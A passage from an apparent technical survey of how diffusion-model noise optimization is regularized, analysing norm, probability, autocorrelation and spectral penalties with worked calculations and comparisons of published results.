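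### ORIGEN's objection

Min, Choi and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *ORIGEN*, which compares ReNO with their method for controlling which way objects face in a generated image. They argue that gradient ascent with the norm penalty seeks modes, meaning it moves towards individual high-scoring points instead of sampling from a distribution. They combine the reward and K into one function, Φ. Gradient ascent approximates a continuous flow uphill on Φ, and if that flow runs long enough, it ends at maxima of Φ. Some may be local maxima with a low reward, and nothing in the procedure requires the final vectors to be distributed like Gaussian noise.

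The paper's derivation has an error that doesn't affect this conclusion. It prints the first term of K as (d − 1) log ‖z‖², which is twice the correct value and would put the best length at 181 instead of 128.

They illustrate the argument with a two-dimensional generator whose outputs form two clusters. The reward has a bump at the centre of each cluster, one ten times as tall as the other. ReNO's samples failed to match the intended distribution, which balances the reward against closeness to the original Gaussian. However, using two dimensions exaggerates part of the problem. The length of a two-dimensional Gaussian draw averages 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.66, so moving every draw to length 1, where K peaks, visibly distorts the distribution. At d = 16,384, the standard deviation is about half a percent of the length, and the same distortion would be hard to notice.

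K is at its maximum everywhere on the sphere of radius √(d − 1). Without a reward, maximizing K therefore moves each draw slightly inwards or outwards and keeps its direction, so the noise doesn't collapse to a few points. Any collapse in direction has to come from the reward.

Both parts of the objection are correct at least for a linear reward a · z, where a is a fixed vector, and this case shows how such a collapse can happen. At any given length, the reward is highest when z points along a, so Φ has a single maximum in that direction, at a length of about √(d − 1) + ‖a‖/(2w). Every starting vector ends up there, except one that points exactly the opposite way, so the draws all become the same scaled copy of a. If a is a smooth ramp or a checkerboard, the noise becomes one too, with K close to its maximum.

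Fifty steps may be too few to reach that point. If ‖a‖ = 0.1 and the noise starts perpendicular to a, ReNO's learning rate and momentum could turn the noise to within roughly 23 degrees of a, a correlation of 0.92. That is close to a worst case, because the gradient of a real reward changes as the image changes.

The image experiments give less clear evidence about the norm penalty because they compare whole search procedures. ORIGEN achieved more accurate orientations than ReNO with the same generator and reward, but it also replaces gradient ascent with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. Gradient ascent can get stuck at local maxima with any regularizer.

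There is also some evidence against the claim that mode-seeking reduces variety. Eyring and colleagues generated images from 50 starting vectors for each of 110 prompts and used DINO, an image-recognition network, to measure how similar the images were. ReNO made the images more varied, lowering average similarity from 0.770 to 0.712 for SD-Turbo and from 0.835 to 0.763 for SDXL-Turbo. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, since ReNO stops long before it would converge. Eyring and colleagues suggest that the optimization adds structure to the noise, which makes the vectors differ from one another more than ordinary draws do. If they are right, some of the added variety comes from noise that has left the typical set in a way the norm penalty wouldn't detect.

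## Penalizing improbable means and covariances

The norm penalty depends only on the length of the noise vector. Direct Noise Optimization, the method of Tang and colleagues, uses a regularizer that also depends on the average of the entries and whether they vary together. It estimates the probability that a fresh Gaussian draw would stray as far as the current vector does, and lowers the objective as that probability falls. It doesn't pull these statistics towards exact target values.

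### From a vector to two bounds

The calculation starts by cutting the vector z into m pieces, z₁ to zₘ, each with k entries, so that d = m · k. If z is Gaussian, the pieces are independent draws from a k-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Their average should be close to zero, and their covariance matrix should be close to the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two numbers measure the deviations:

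A = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖ and B = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖.

A is the length of the vector obtained by averaging the pieces. B is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two matrices. B grows if the entries have the wrong variance or if entries in different positions of a piece are correlated.

Standard results from high-dimensional statistics, called concentration inequalities, limit the probability that a Gaussian draw deviates by more than a given amount:

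p_mean = min{1, 2 · exp(−mA²/(2k))}

p_cov = min{1, 2 · exp(−ms²/2)}, where s = max{0, √(1 + B) − 1 − √(k/m)}.

The term √(k/m) allows for the error in any covariance matrix estimated from m pieces. The outer "min" caps the bounds at 1, since a probability can't be higher. The preprint has "max" instead, which must be a misprint. With "max", neither bound could fall below 1, so all improbable vectors would get the same score and no gradient. The near-zero values that Tang and colleagues report would also be impossible.

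### The bounds for 16,384 numbers

With d = 16,384 and k = 2, there are m = 8,192 pairs. The mean bound becomes 2 · exp(−2048A²), and the allowance √(k/m) is 1/64, or about 0.016.

For the zero vector, A = 0 and the mean bound is 1, its highest value. The covariance matrix is all zeros, so B = 1 and s = 0.414 − 0.016 = 0.399. The covariance bound is therefore about 2 · exp(−651), or 1 in 10²⁸². Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so a program has to compute the logarithm directly.

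The mean bound detects the earlier shift of 0.05 in every entry, which barely changed the length. If both positions in the pairs averaged zero before the shift, A² = 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and the bound is 2 · exp(−10.24), or about 0.00007. The covariance bound stays at 1 because the shift changes each entry of the covariance matrix by only 0.0025.

These bounds are loose. For pairs, the exact probability of a deviation larger than A is exp(−mA²/2), which is about 1 in 800 million for the shifted vector. The bound is about 56,000 times larger, so it can serve as a warning signal but not as an estimate of how often the vector would occur.

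The cap leaves a zone where the penalty has no gradient. The mean bound is 1 whenever A is below 0.018, as it is for three quarters of fresh draws. The covariance bound is 1 whenever B is below 0.058, and only about one fresh draw in 700 exceeds that. This zone is an advantage over the norm penalty, which pulls every vector towards the same length even if its initial length was ordinary.

### Shuffling the entries

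Dividing the vector into fixed pairs compares each entry with only one other. Tang and colleagues therefore shuffle the entries many times and recompute both bounds after each shuffle. They reason that a Gaussian vector has the same distribution however its entries are ordered, so if a shuffled version is improbable, the original is too.

They combine the results in two ways. The indicator P(z), which they use to monitor a run, is the smallest bound found in 100 random shuffles. The penalty uses the average logarithm instead, because an average is smoother to optimize. The full objective is

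max over z of r(M(z)) + γ · E[log p_mean + log p_cov],

where E is the average over random shuffles and γ is the weight.

Taking the smallest of so many bounds gives low values even for good noise. With k = 2, the formula gives a median P(z) of about 0.26 for fresh draws, so a value of 0.1 is unremarkable but 0.0001 is unusual.

### Settings and the strength of the penalty

| Setting | Brightness and darkness | Learned rewards |
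|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| Piece size k | 2 | 2 |
| Random shuffles per step | 100 | 100 |
| Weight γ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.01 |
| Random seeds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| GPU memory | About 15 GB | About 20 GB |

Tang and colleagues chose the lower weight for the learned rewards because those rewards are less likely to push images out of distribution. But the effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the reward. With γ = 1, the penalty is close to a hard limit for brightness, because brightness can rise by at most 1, and even that gain couldn't offset the penalty for moving the mean by more than about 2.4 standard deviations of a fresh draw's mean.

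If the scores enter the objective on their usual scales, a weight of γ = 0.1 restricts the noise much less for some of the three learned rewards than for others. The Aesthetic Score rose by about 3.2 points in five minutes of optimization, enough to offset the penalty for a shift of 11 standard deviations. HPSv2 rose by only 0.046, which would offset the penalty for a shift of fewer than two. Tang and colleagues recommend tuning γ for each reward and prompt on a few samples and a few steps.

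Most of the experiments also optimize the noise vector that the sampler adds at each of 50 steps, about 819,000 numbers in total. If the penalty treats these as one long vector, a shift that affects all of them becomes much easier to detect, but a shift in only one step's vector becomes harder to detect. Adding 0.05 to every number in one step's vector moves the overall mean by 0.001, which is less than one standard deviation of that mean, but it moves the vector's own mean by 6.4 standard deviations.

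### Brightness and darkness

The main test of the penalty uses rewards that conflict with the prompt. Tang and colleagues maximized brightness for "black <animal>" prompts and darkness for "white <animal>" prompts, choosing the animal at random from a list. They ran each setting with and without the penalty. An image can become brighter or darker, for instance through its background, and still satisfy the prompt as long as the animal keeps its colour.

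The penalty slightly slowed the rise in reward, and the images matched their prompts better throughout the run. At nearly equal rewards, animals generated without the penalty were still more likely to have the wrong colour, so the penalty does more than limit optimization, and stopping early can't fully replace it.

P(z) also stayed higher in the regularized runs, and it rose and fell with how well the image matched the prompt. The higher P(z) is weak evidence, because the penalty is made of the same bounds as P(z). The association with prompt match within unregularized runs, such as the one with the duck, is more informative.

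Brightness is probably a favourable test for this penalty. A reward that weights every pixel equally is likely to lead to uniform shifts in the noise, which the mean bound detects best. A reward for texture or composition could change the noise without changing its mean or variance.

### Learned rewards

The penalty mattered less when Tang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore. P(z) fell much more slowly without the penalty than it had in the brightness runs, so there was less drift to prevent. With the penalty, P(z) remained stable and the held-out rewards improved. In the Aesthetic Score runs, the penalty did not significantly affect the speed of optimization, but it stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from declining.

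Tang and colleagues also compared the regularized method with several alternatives. Best-of-N sampling generates many images from fresh noise and keeps the one with the highest reward. DDPO and AlignProp retrain the generator to produce images with higher rewards.

| Method | GPU time | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, no optimization | 2 seconds | 5.367 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
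| Direct Noise Optimization | 1 minute | 5.754 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| Direct Noise Optimization | 3 minutes | 7.202 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| Direct Noise Optimization | 5 minutes | 8.587 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes | 6.531 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DDPO | About 56 hours of training | 7.180 | 0.287 | Not reported |
| AlignProp | About 12 hours of training | 8.940 | 0.330 | Not reported |

The times are not directly comparable, because noise optimization takes minutes for every image, while a generator is retrained once and then makes images quickly. At five minutes each, about 144 optimized images take as long as AlignProp's training. Using fewer sampling steps speeds up optimization. In one minute, the Aesthetic Score reached 6.773 with 20 steps, compared with 5.754 with 50.

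Best-of-N is the more useful comparison for judging the noise, because all of its vectors are Gaussian draws. Ten minutes of sampling reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.531, while five minutes of optimization reached 8.587. The optimized reward is far above what a moderate number of ordinary draws provides, but the gap doesn't prove that the optimized noise is atypical, because gradients are a faster way to search.

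An earlier version of the paper also lists an Aesthetic Score of 10.68 after ten minutes with the penalty. People rated the predictor's training images from 1 to 10, so a score above 10 probably doesn't measure beauty. The penalty could keep every mean and covariance within its normal range and still allow such a score, since the reward model itself may be wrong. In the comparison by Zhai and colleagues, participants strongly preferred MIRA to the regularized method, which also suggests that the penalty leaves visible problems.

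### Rewards without gradients

Direct Noise Optimization also has a version for rewards that return only a score. The generator is still differentiable, so the method only has to estimate the reward's gradient with respect to the image. One way is to add random noise to the finished image and measure how the score changes. But a reward model trained on clean images may give meaningless scores to noisy ones.

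Tang and colleagues instead perturb the noise vector and generate a new image from it. If x = M(z) is the current image and x′ = M(z + μξ) is the new one, where ξ is Gaussian and μ is small, they average

(r(x′) − r(x)) · (x′ − x)

over several perturbations. The average points roughly towards images with higher scores, and the program carries it back through the generator as if it were the reward's true gradient. They used μ = 0.02, which raises the variance of the vector by only 0.04%. If z is typical, the perturbed vectors are too, and the reward model scores only images that the generator would normally make.

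They compared this estimator with one that perturbs the image and one that treats the generator and reward together as a black box. The rewards were small JPEG file size and the Aesthetic Score, with its gradient withheld. They used 4 perturbations for the new estimator, 8 for the image-based one and 16 for the black-box one, so that each method took the same time per step. The new estimator was the fastest and ended with the highest scores on both rewards. Perturbing the image worked poorly for the Aesthetic Score, as expected. These runs did not include the probability penalty, so they don't show whether the penalty works with estimated gradients.

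### Sensitivity to the settings

Tang and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, again using the darkness reward. A larger γ slowed the optimization and reduced reward hacking. The number of shuffles had little effect as long as it was large enough, and they chose 100.

Piece size had a clearer effect. Pieces of 2 or 10 entries worked better than single entries, and pieces of 100 worked poorly. The table applies the formulas to the two earlier examples, with d = 16,384 and any leftover entries dropped.

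| k | Mean bound after adding 0.05 to every entry | Covariance bound for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 2 · exp(−1353) |
| 2 | 0.00007 | 2 · exp(−651) |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2 · exp(−92) |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 100, only 163 pieces are available to estimate a 100 × 100 covariance matrix. The allowance for estimation error is so large that even the zero vector passes both tests. Optimizing the noise from all 50 steps reduces the problem by providing more pieces, but the bounds still weaken as k grows.

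The poor result for k = 1 is harder to explain. The formulas give the strictest bounds on the mean and variance for single entries. Tang and colleagues attribute the result to the missing covariance, since a piece with one entry has no second entry to compare it with. However, the random shuffles remove most of the information a covariance could add.

### Why shuffling hides patterns

Averaging over every possible order of z's values makes the penalty independent of their original order, because rearranging z first leaves the set of arrangements unchanged. The penalty therefore depends only on the histogram of the values, so a Gaussian draw gets the same penalty as the same numbers sorted into a smooth ramp. With 100 random shuffles, the penalty varies slightly between calculations, but in the same way for both vectors.

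The justification for shuffling is correct in that an improbable shuffled vector implies an improbable original. But the reverse doesn't hold, because shuffling makes almost any pattern look like noise.

With k = 2, the penalty checks little more than the mean and variance of the entries. After a random shuffle, the average product of two paired entries is close to the square of the overall mean, so their covariance mostly repeats what the mean bound measures. The checkerboard of +1 and −1 passes this check, even though its histogram is far from Gaussian.

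More realistic patterns can also escape the penalty. Suppose the optimizer adds 0.2 to every entry in two of the four channels and subtracts 0.2 from every entry in the other two. Each channel's mean is then about 13 standard deviations from zero, but the overall mean is unchanged and the overall variance rises only from 1 to 1.04, which is usually too little to activate the penalty. A reward for a particular colour could plausibly cause such a change, because the decoder uses the channels differently.

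The same argument casts doubt on one of the demonstrations of P(z). Tang and colleagues report that P(z) places their repeated vector, made of four copies of one sequence, in a low-probability region. But shuffling scatters the copies, so two copies of the same number rarely form a pair. The mean and variance of a repeated vector vary more than usual from draw to draw, but this lowers the median P(z) only from about 0.26 to 0.16. About one repeated vector in fifteen would score below 0.01. The low P(z) they report could have come from an unlucky draw, or from a comparison that the published formula doesn't include.

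### How random shuffles might still help

The optimizer draws 100 new shuffles at each step instead of computing the average over all orders. The gradient from such a small sample contains random errors that could disrupt a pattern.

A shuffle assigns half of a vector's entries to the first position in a pair and half to the second. Even if the vector's mean is exactly zero, the first half may by chance average slightly above zero and the second half slightly below. If the difference is large enough to bring the mean bound below 1, the gradient lowers every entry in the first half and raises every entry in the second. The next shuffle divides the entries differently, so over many shuffles each entry receives a series of small changes unrelated to its location in the image. On a smooth ramp, these changes would appear as speckle.

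With γ = 1 and d = 16,384, the formula gives a typical random push of about 0.00026 per entry after averaging over 100 shuffles. This is small, but the reward's gradient can be smaller. If brightness rises by 0.3 over 50 steps that each move every entry by 0.01, the reward's gradient is only about 0.00004 per entry. Adam averages recent gradients, which cancels part of the randomness but probably leaves it about as large as the reward's contribution.

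This mechanism would explain why k = 1 did worse. With single entries, shuffling changes neither the mean nor the variance, so the gradient has no random part. The test of the number of shuffles is evidence against it. More shuffles should average out the random pushes and weaken the effect, but the number made little difference once it was large enough. Adam complicates the comparison because it rescales the gradients. A direct test would compare the penalty with an equal amount of random noise added to each step.

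Even if the pushes help, they don't target the pattern. They cover it with speckle, while the reward can continue to strengthen it.

### Testing the original order

A simple remedy is to also compute the bounds for the unshuffled vector. The published objective has no separate term for this, and a random shuffle will practically never reproduce the original order. Adding the term requires one evaluation beyond the existing 100.

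If the program reads each channel row by row, the pairs for k = 2 are horizontal neighbours. In the sorted vector, the two entries of each pair are almost equal, so their covariance is close to 1 instead of 0. This gives B ≈ 1, as for the zero vector, and the same bound of about 2 · exp(−651). The checkerboard has a covariance of −1 and also gets that bound. There is therefore good reason to expect an implementation with this extra test to work better with k = 2 than with k = 1.

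The extra term needs enough weight to matter. If it counts as one of 101 orders in the average, the ramp's penalty is about 6.4 points at γ = 1 and 0.64 at γ = 0.1. The 0.64-point penalty is small compared with the 3.2-point gain in Aesthetic Score. Giving the original order its own full weight avoids this dilution.

Comparing only horizontal neighbours still misses many patterns. If every second row copies the row above it, each pair contains two independent numbers and the covariance is normal. Reading the latent column by column would reveal the copied rows, but not the four repeated sequences, because their matching entries are a quarter of the vector apart. Comparing entries at every possible distance and direction gives the autocorrelation, which contains the same information as the power spectrum.

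## Penalizing patterns with autocorrelation and the power spectrum

The sorted ramp has all the right values but is not white noise, which also requires every entry to be unrelated to all the others. The autocorrelation measures such relations one shift at a time:

C(δ) = (1/d) · Σ z(x) · z(x + δ).

The sum runs over all positions x in the latent, and δ is a shift across or down that wraps around at the edges. For a fresh draw, C(0) is the average square, which is about 1. At any other shift, the products largely cancel and C(δ) is near zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a checkerboard of +1 and −1, C(δ) is +1 or −1 at every shift. If the right half of each channel copies the left half, C(δ) reaches 1 at a shift of half the width, which the neighbour check does not cover.

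### Penalties built for image editing

Researchers first used autocorrelation penalties to recover noise from existing images. *Spatial Latent Representations in Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Generation* (2023) describes an early version from StyleGAN2, part of the family of image generators that preceded diffusion models. This version penalizes products of adjacent entries in each noise map at several resolutions and resets the map to mean 0 and variance 1 after every step.

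Parmar, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation*, adapted the idea to diffusion models in a method named Pix2Pix-Zero. To edit a photograph, they invert it into noise and then generate a new image from that noise with altered text information. They found that the noise the network predicts during inversion is often not white, which makes the photograph hard to edit. Their penalty acts on this predicted noise:

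L_auto = L_pair + λ · L_KL.

L_pair sums squared autocorrelations at horizontal and vertical shifts across four resolutions, from 64 × 64 down to 8 × 8, using the same 2 × 2 averaging as the cake test. Checking every shift would be slow, so the program picks one at random in each iteration. L_KL pulls the mean towards 0 and the variance towards 1. It replaces StyleGAN2's exact reset, which made the denoising diverge.

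The squares are essential, although the printed formula omits them. Without squares, the sum over all shifts along a row equals the square of the row's total minus the sum of its squared entries. This averages zero for white noise but is −64 for a 64-entry checkerboard row, so minimizing the printed formula would favour the checkerboard over noise.

Even with squares, L_pair misses some patterns. It compares entries only within a channel, so it doesn't detect when all four channels are identical. It also checks only horizontal and vertical shifts, not diagonal ones, so it misses a channel whose lower half repeats the upper half moved sideways by 32 entries.

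The penalty made little difference to editing with Stable Diffusion v1.4. In tests with 250 images per task, the share of edits that CLIP judged successful rose from 72.0% to 72.4% (one image) for turning cats into dogs and from 32.4% to 35.2% for turning sketches into oil pastels, and stayed at 94.0% for turning horses into zebras. Parmar and colleagues saw a clearer benefit with a smaller model trained only on bedrooms, where edits without the penalty had noticeable artifacts.

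*ReNoise* (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) keeps L_pair but replaces L_KL. It adds random noise to the photograph, runs the network on the result, and compares, in small patches such as 4 × 4 entries, the network's noise prediction with the one from inversion. The target is therefore the network's prediction for a properly noised image, and this prediction need not be perfectly white.

In their tests on SDXL-Turbo, adding the penalty lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructed photograph from 21.5 to 18.4 decibels, where higher means closer to the original. A separate correction step raised it to 22.1. Some loss is plausible because the patterns in inverted noise carry information about the photograph. Reward optimization has a similar conflict, since a penalty on patterns can also remove changes needed to raise the reward.

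### The moment losses

Hwang and colleagues designed their penalty for reward optimization. They treat the d entries as d samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution and check the samples' values, then their spectrum.

The check on values uses moments, which are averages of powers. For a standard Gaussian, every odd moment is 0, and the second, fourth and sixth are 1, 3 and 15. A distribution with all the right moments must be Gaussian. The loss for the nth moment is

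L_n = | |(1/d) Σ zᵢⁿ|^(1/n) − μₙ^(1/n) |,

where μₙ is the Gaussian value. The roots put different moments on a similar scale. L₁ is the absolute value of the mean, and L₂ equals |‖z‖/√d − 1|, the relative error in length. Hwang and colleagues use only these two, having found that they suffice in practice when combined with the spectral loss. The theorem about all moments gives no such assurance, since many distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. The checkerboard, for example, has L₁ = L₂ = 0, but its fourth moment is 1 instead of 3.

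### How earlier penalties reduce to moments

Several older penalties turn out to constrain the same few moments.

| Penalty | Where it is lowest | Corresponding losses |
|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | Average square of 1 − 1/d | L₂, for large d |
| KL penalty | Mean 0 and variance 1 | L₁ and L₂ |
| Kurtosis penalty | Fourth moment of 3 after standardizing the entries | L₄, with L₁ and L₂ |
| Probability penalty | Mean 0 and identity covariance | L₁ and the spectral loss |

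The norm penalty leads to L₂ because −K is smallest when ‖z‖² = d − 1. The average squared entry of z is then 1 − 1/d, which approaches the Gaussian second moment of 1 as d grows.

The KL penalty first fits a Gaussian to the entries, with their mean μ and variance σ², then measures its divergence from the standard Gaussian:

L_KL = ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

If m is the average square, then σ² = m − μ², so L_KL is approximately −K/d plus a constant plus μ²/2. The KL penalty is thus a norm penalty with a small added term that penalizes a non-zero mean. This fits the results of Chang and colleagues, who optimized the Aesthetic Score on SDXL-Turbo and got nearly the same score with both penalties, 6.59 with KL and 6.63 with the norm.

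The kurtosis penalty is (κ − 3)², where κ is the fourth moment after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This penalty is small whenever L₁, L₂ and L₄ are all small. If κ were the raw fourth moment instead, the penalty would have the same minimum as L₄.

These equivalences concern where the penalties are lowest, but penalties with the same minimum can still affect reward optimization differently. Under the norm penalty, even a weak reward can shift the length a little. L₂ has a sharp corner at its minimum and pulls toward it with constant strength from either side, so a weak reward can't change the length at all, but one strong enough to overcome the pull can keep changing it.

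### What the spectrum of white noise looks like

None of the moment losses depends on the order of the entries, so Hwang and colleagues add a loss on the Fourier transform,

ẑₖ = Σ zₙ · exp(−2πikn/d), with n running from 0 to d − 1.

The real part of ẑₖ is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by cos(2πkn/d), and the imaginary part is the same sum with −sin(2πkn/d) in place of the cosine. For Gaussian noise, the two parts are independent Gaussians, each with variance d/2, the sum of the squared cosines or sines. Dividing ẑₖ by √d reduces each variance to 1/2.

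The normalized magnitude aₖ = |ẑₖ|/√d is the distance of this pair from zero. Its density at r is 2r · exp(−r²), which peaks at 1/√2, or about 0.707, and has mean √π/2, about 0.886, and standard deviation about 0.463. At k = 0 and k = d/2, the imaginary part is zero, so the magnitude is instead the absolute value of one standard Gaussian number.

### Why each magnitude should not have its own target

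The norm penalty came from the likelihood of the vector's length, so an obvious next step is to maximize the likelihood of every Fourier magnitude. That means minimizing

Σ (−log(2aₖ) + aₖ²).

Each term is smallest at aₖ = 0.707, where −1/aₖ + 2aₖ = 0. The optimizer would move all the magnitudes to that value, even though real noise has many below 0.3 and many above 1.5. Hwang and colleagues reject this loss because it removes this natural variation and distorts the distribution of the entries.

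The loss also makes the vector too short. The squared magnitudes add up to the squared length of z, so if each is 1/2, the squared length is d/2. With d = 65,536, the length falls from 256 to 181. A vector with one entry of 181 and zeros everywhere else looks nothing like Gaussian noise, yet it minimizes the loss exactly because it has magnitude 0.707 at every frequency.

The likelihood worked for the length because lengths barely vary between draws, so nearly every draw has a length close to the most likely one. A single magnitude varies by about half its mean, so its most likely value doesn't describe a typical draw well.

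### Averaging groups of 16

Averaging reduces that variation. The mean of 16 independent magnitudes has a standard deviation of 0.463/4, or 0.116, and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Hwang and colleagues therefore divide the frequencies into random groups B and use

L_power = average over groups of |(1/16) Σ aₖ − 0.875|, with k running over the group.

The target of 0.875 approximates the exact mean of 0.886. The gap is a tenth of the standard deviation of a group average, so it should have little effect.

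Within a group, the loss pushes all 16 magnitudes up or down by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them. L₂ also maintains their spread. A correct length makes the average of aₖ² equal to 1, so if the average magnitude is 0.875, their variance must be 1 − 0.875², or 0.234, compared with the true value of 0.215.

The full penalty is L₁ + L₂ + 25 · L_power. When optimizing for a reward, Hwang and colleagues rescale the penalty's gradient to match the size of the reward's gradient, so the weight of 25 sets only the balance among the three terms.

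### The checkerboard in two dimensions

The spectrum reacts strongly to a checkerboard, a pattern that the mean and variance miss. On a 256 × 256 grid with d = 65,536 entries, the checkerboard z(x, y) = (−1)^(x + y) has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as standard Gaussian noise. A two-dimensional Fourier transform multiplies the grid by a wave at each frequency, entry by entry, and sums the products. At frequency (128, 128), the wave also alternates in sign between neighboring entries, so it matches the checkerboard everywhere. All 65,536 products equal 1, so their sum is 65,536. Dividing by √d = 256 gives a normalized magnitude of 256, where about 0.886 is expected.

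At all other frequencies, the products cancel, so the magnitude is zero. The single peak has power 256² = 65,536, which accounts for the vector's whole squared length.

L_power reacts mostly to the empty frequencies. Of the 4,096 groups, one contains the peak and has an average of 16, and the others have averages of 0. The loss is

(4,095 × 0.875 + 15.125)/4,096 = 0.878,

compared with about 0.093 for a fresh draw. The peak itself contributes less than 0.004. With the weight of 25, the penalty is about 22 for the checkerboard and 2.3 for noise.

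This calculation keeps the entries in their original order, whereas the published method shuffles them first, which hides patterns, as it does in the probability penalty. But even in the original order, a perfect checkerboard would be hard to repair. Standard software assigns no gradient to a magnitude of exactly zero, so the loss could only shrink the peak, leaving a fainter checkerboard. Adding a little noise would fix this.

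### The link to covariance matching

The spectral loss and the covariance part of the probability penalty have the same aim, because the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation:

aₖ² = Σ C(r) · exp(−2πikr/d).

If the expected power is 1 at every frequency, the expected autocorrelation is 1 at zero shift and 0 elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues then cut the vector into pieces, as the probability penalty does, and conclude that the covariance of the pieces is close to the identity matrix.

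The spectral method is faster for long-range patterns. Computing covariances for pieces of length k takes time proportional to d · k and captures only relations between entries less than k apart. The fast Fourier transform covers every distance in time proportional to d · log d. In their comparisons, Hwang and colleagues ran the probability penalty's released code with its default of k = 4.

The proof assumes the noise comes from a stationary process, in which the correlation between two entries depends on the distance between them but not on their location. The assumption is necessary because the autocorrelation averages over all locations. Suppose each entry in a sequence has a correlation of 0.4 with its immediate neighbours and none with the rest. Flipping the signs of every second pair of entries leaves the correlation at 0.4 within each pair but changes it to −0.4 between the end of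 one pair and the start of the next. These correlations cancel in the autocorrelation, so the expected spectrum is flat even though the covariance of the pairs has 0.4 off the diagonal instead of 0.

Optimized noise is unlikely to be stationary, since a picture usually has its subject in one place and its background in another. The optimizer might make the noise stronger on one side, such as by giving the right half of the latent a variance of 1.5 and the left half 0.5. The overall variance is still 1 and the expected power is the same at every frequency, so L₁, L₂ and L_power all stay near their usual values. The fourth moment rises from 3 to 3.75, which is about 20 standard deviations at d = 65,536, so adding L₄ would reveal this particular fault.

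### Tests on structured noise

Hwang and colleagues tested the penalties without a reward on FLUX, whose noise vector has 65,536 entries in their setup. They started from a checkerboard, optimized each penalty alone, and generated an image with the prompt "A guitar". The KL, kurtosis and norm penalties left strong checkerboard artifacts even after 10,000 iterations. The probability penalty improved the values and the spectrum, but some structure remained visible in the noise and the image had unnatural textures. The spectral penalty produced noise with no visible pattern and a clean image, in about one fiftieth of the time the probability penalty took.

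The first three failures follow from the formulas. The norm, KL and kurtosis penalties give equal entries equal gradients, so they can change the two shades of a checkerboard but not break up its squares. The time saving is also plausible, because the probability penalty repeats its calculation for 100 shuffles at every step.

Chang and colleagues provide an outside comparison from a more realistic starting point, their half-noise cake latent. They ran each penalty for 5,000 steps at its own tuned learning rate, then repeated the divergence measurements at full and quarter resolution.

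| Noise or penalty | Divergence, full resolution | Divergence, quarter resolution | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 0.020 | 1.288 | – |
| KL | 0.013 | 1.334 | 0.41 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.024 | 0.096 | 2.64 |
| ReNoise | 0.670 | 0.697 | 3.09 |
| Spectral penalty with L₁ and L₂ | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| True noise | 0.003 | 0.015 | – |

The spectral penalty almost matched true noise at both resolutions and was much faster than the autocorrelation penalties. Pix2Pix-Zero removed most of the large-scale pattern, while KL removed none of it. This result may understate how well Pix2Pix-Zero can perform, because Chang and colleagues gave its KL term a weight of 1, while Parmar and colleagues used 20.

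In a broader test, Chang and colleagues reimplemented the spectral penalty from its published description and tried it on several kinds of structured noise at different learning rates. It performed very well at a rate of 0.1 but much worse at other rates. Even at 0.1, the vector was still moving too much between steps to count as settled, so they attribute part of the success to the optimizer's random movement.

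The random shuffles are a likely source of this movement, just as they might disrupt patterns under the probability penalty. Here the pushes never weaken, because every shuffle creates new group averages and the absolute value pushes each one towards 0.875 with constant strength, however small the error. That would explain how the method broke up the checkerboard on FLUX even though shuffling prevents the loss from measuring the pattern. It would also explain the dependence on the learning rate, which determines how much random movement each step adds.

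### What a low loss does not guarantee

Hwang and colleagues warn that a low loss does not guarantee Gaussian noise. The latent with unequal halves is one example, since its loss is about the same as a fresh draw's.

A loss far below the normal value is suspicious. A vector whose magnitudes all equal 0.875 has L_power = 0, and its length is 12.5% too short, which adds only 0.125 through L₂. Its total penalty is therefore far lower than the 2.3 of a Gaussian draw. When monitoring L_power, it helps to compare it with the value for fresh noise, about 0.093, and treat a large deviation in either direction as a warning.

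*NoiseTilt* (2026) points out that soft penalties, including this one, cannot guarantee even the properties they measure, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Hwang and Sung responded to this weakness by turning the group averages into constraints that the program can enforce exactly.

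## Matching the distribution of values and neighbouring pairs

The penalties described so far reduce the noise vector to a few summary numbers, such as its length or average power, and many non-Gaussian vectors match Gaussian noise on those numbers. Chang and colleagues designed the entropy penalty to compare whole distributions. It measures how far the histogram of the entries is from a bell curve and how far neighbouring entries are from being independent Gaussian numbers.

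### Giving a single vector a distribution

The natural measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖G) = ∫ p(x) · log(p(x)/g(x)) dx,

where g is the Gaussian density and p is the density of the distribution P that produced the noise. But an optimizer has only one vector, and one vector doesn't determine P.

Chang and colleagues treat the entries of a single latent as repeated observations. A latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers provides 16,384 values and about twice as many pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours. This works if the latent is ergodic, meaning that its statistics are the same everywhere and it is large enough to estimate them.

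Optimized noise may not be ergodic, but the distribution-matching penalty can still detect some uneven vectors. One example is the latent that the spectral penalty missed, which has a variance of 1.5 on one side and 0.5 on the other. The histogram of all its values has a divergence of about 0.009, three times the 0.003 that Chang and colleagues measured for true noise.

Matching the distribution of values alone is not enough. In the same measurements, the latent of an ordinary picture had a divergence of only 0.028, compared with 1.397 for a checkerboard. The latent is highly structured, but mostly in how its values are arranged.

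### From pairs to the whole vector

To include the arrangement, Chang and colleagues model the vector as a pairwise Markov random field. In this model, entries interact directly only with their neighbours:

p(x) = (1/Z) · ∏ ψᵢ(xᵢ) · ∏ ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

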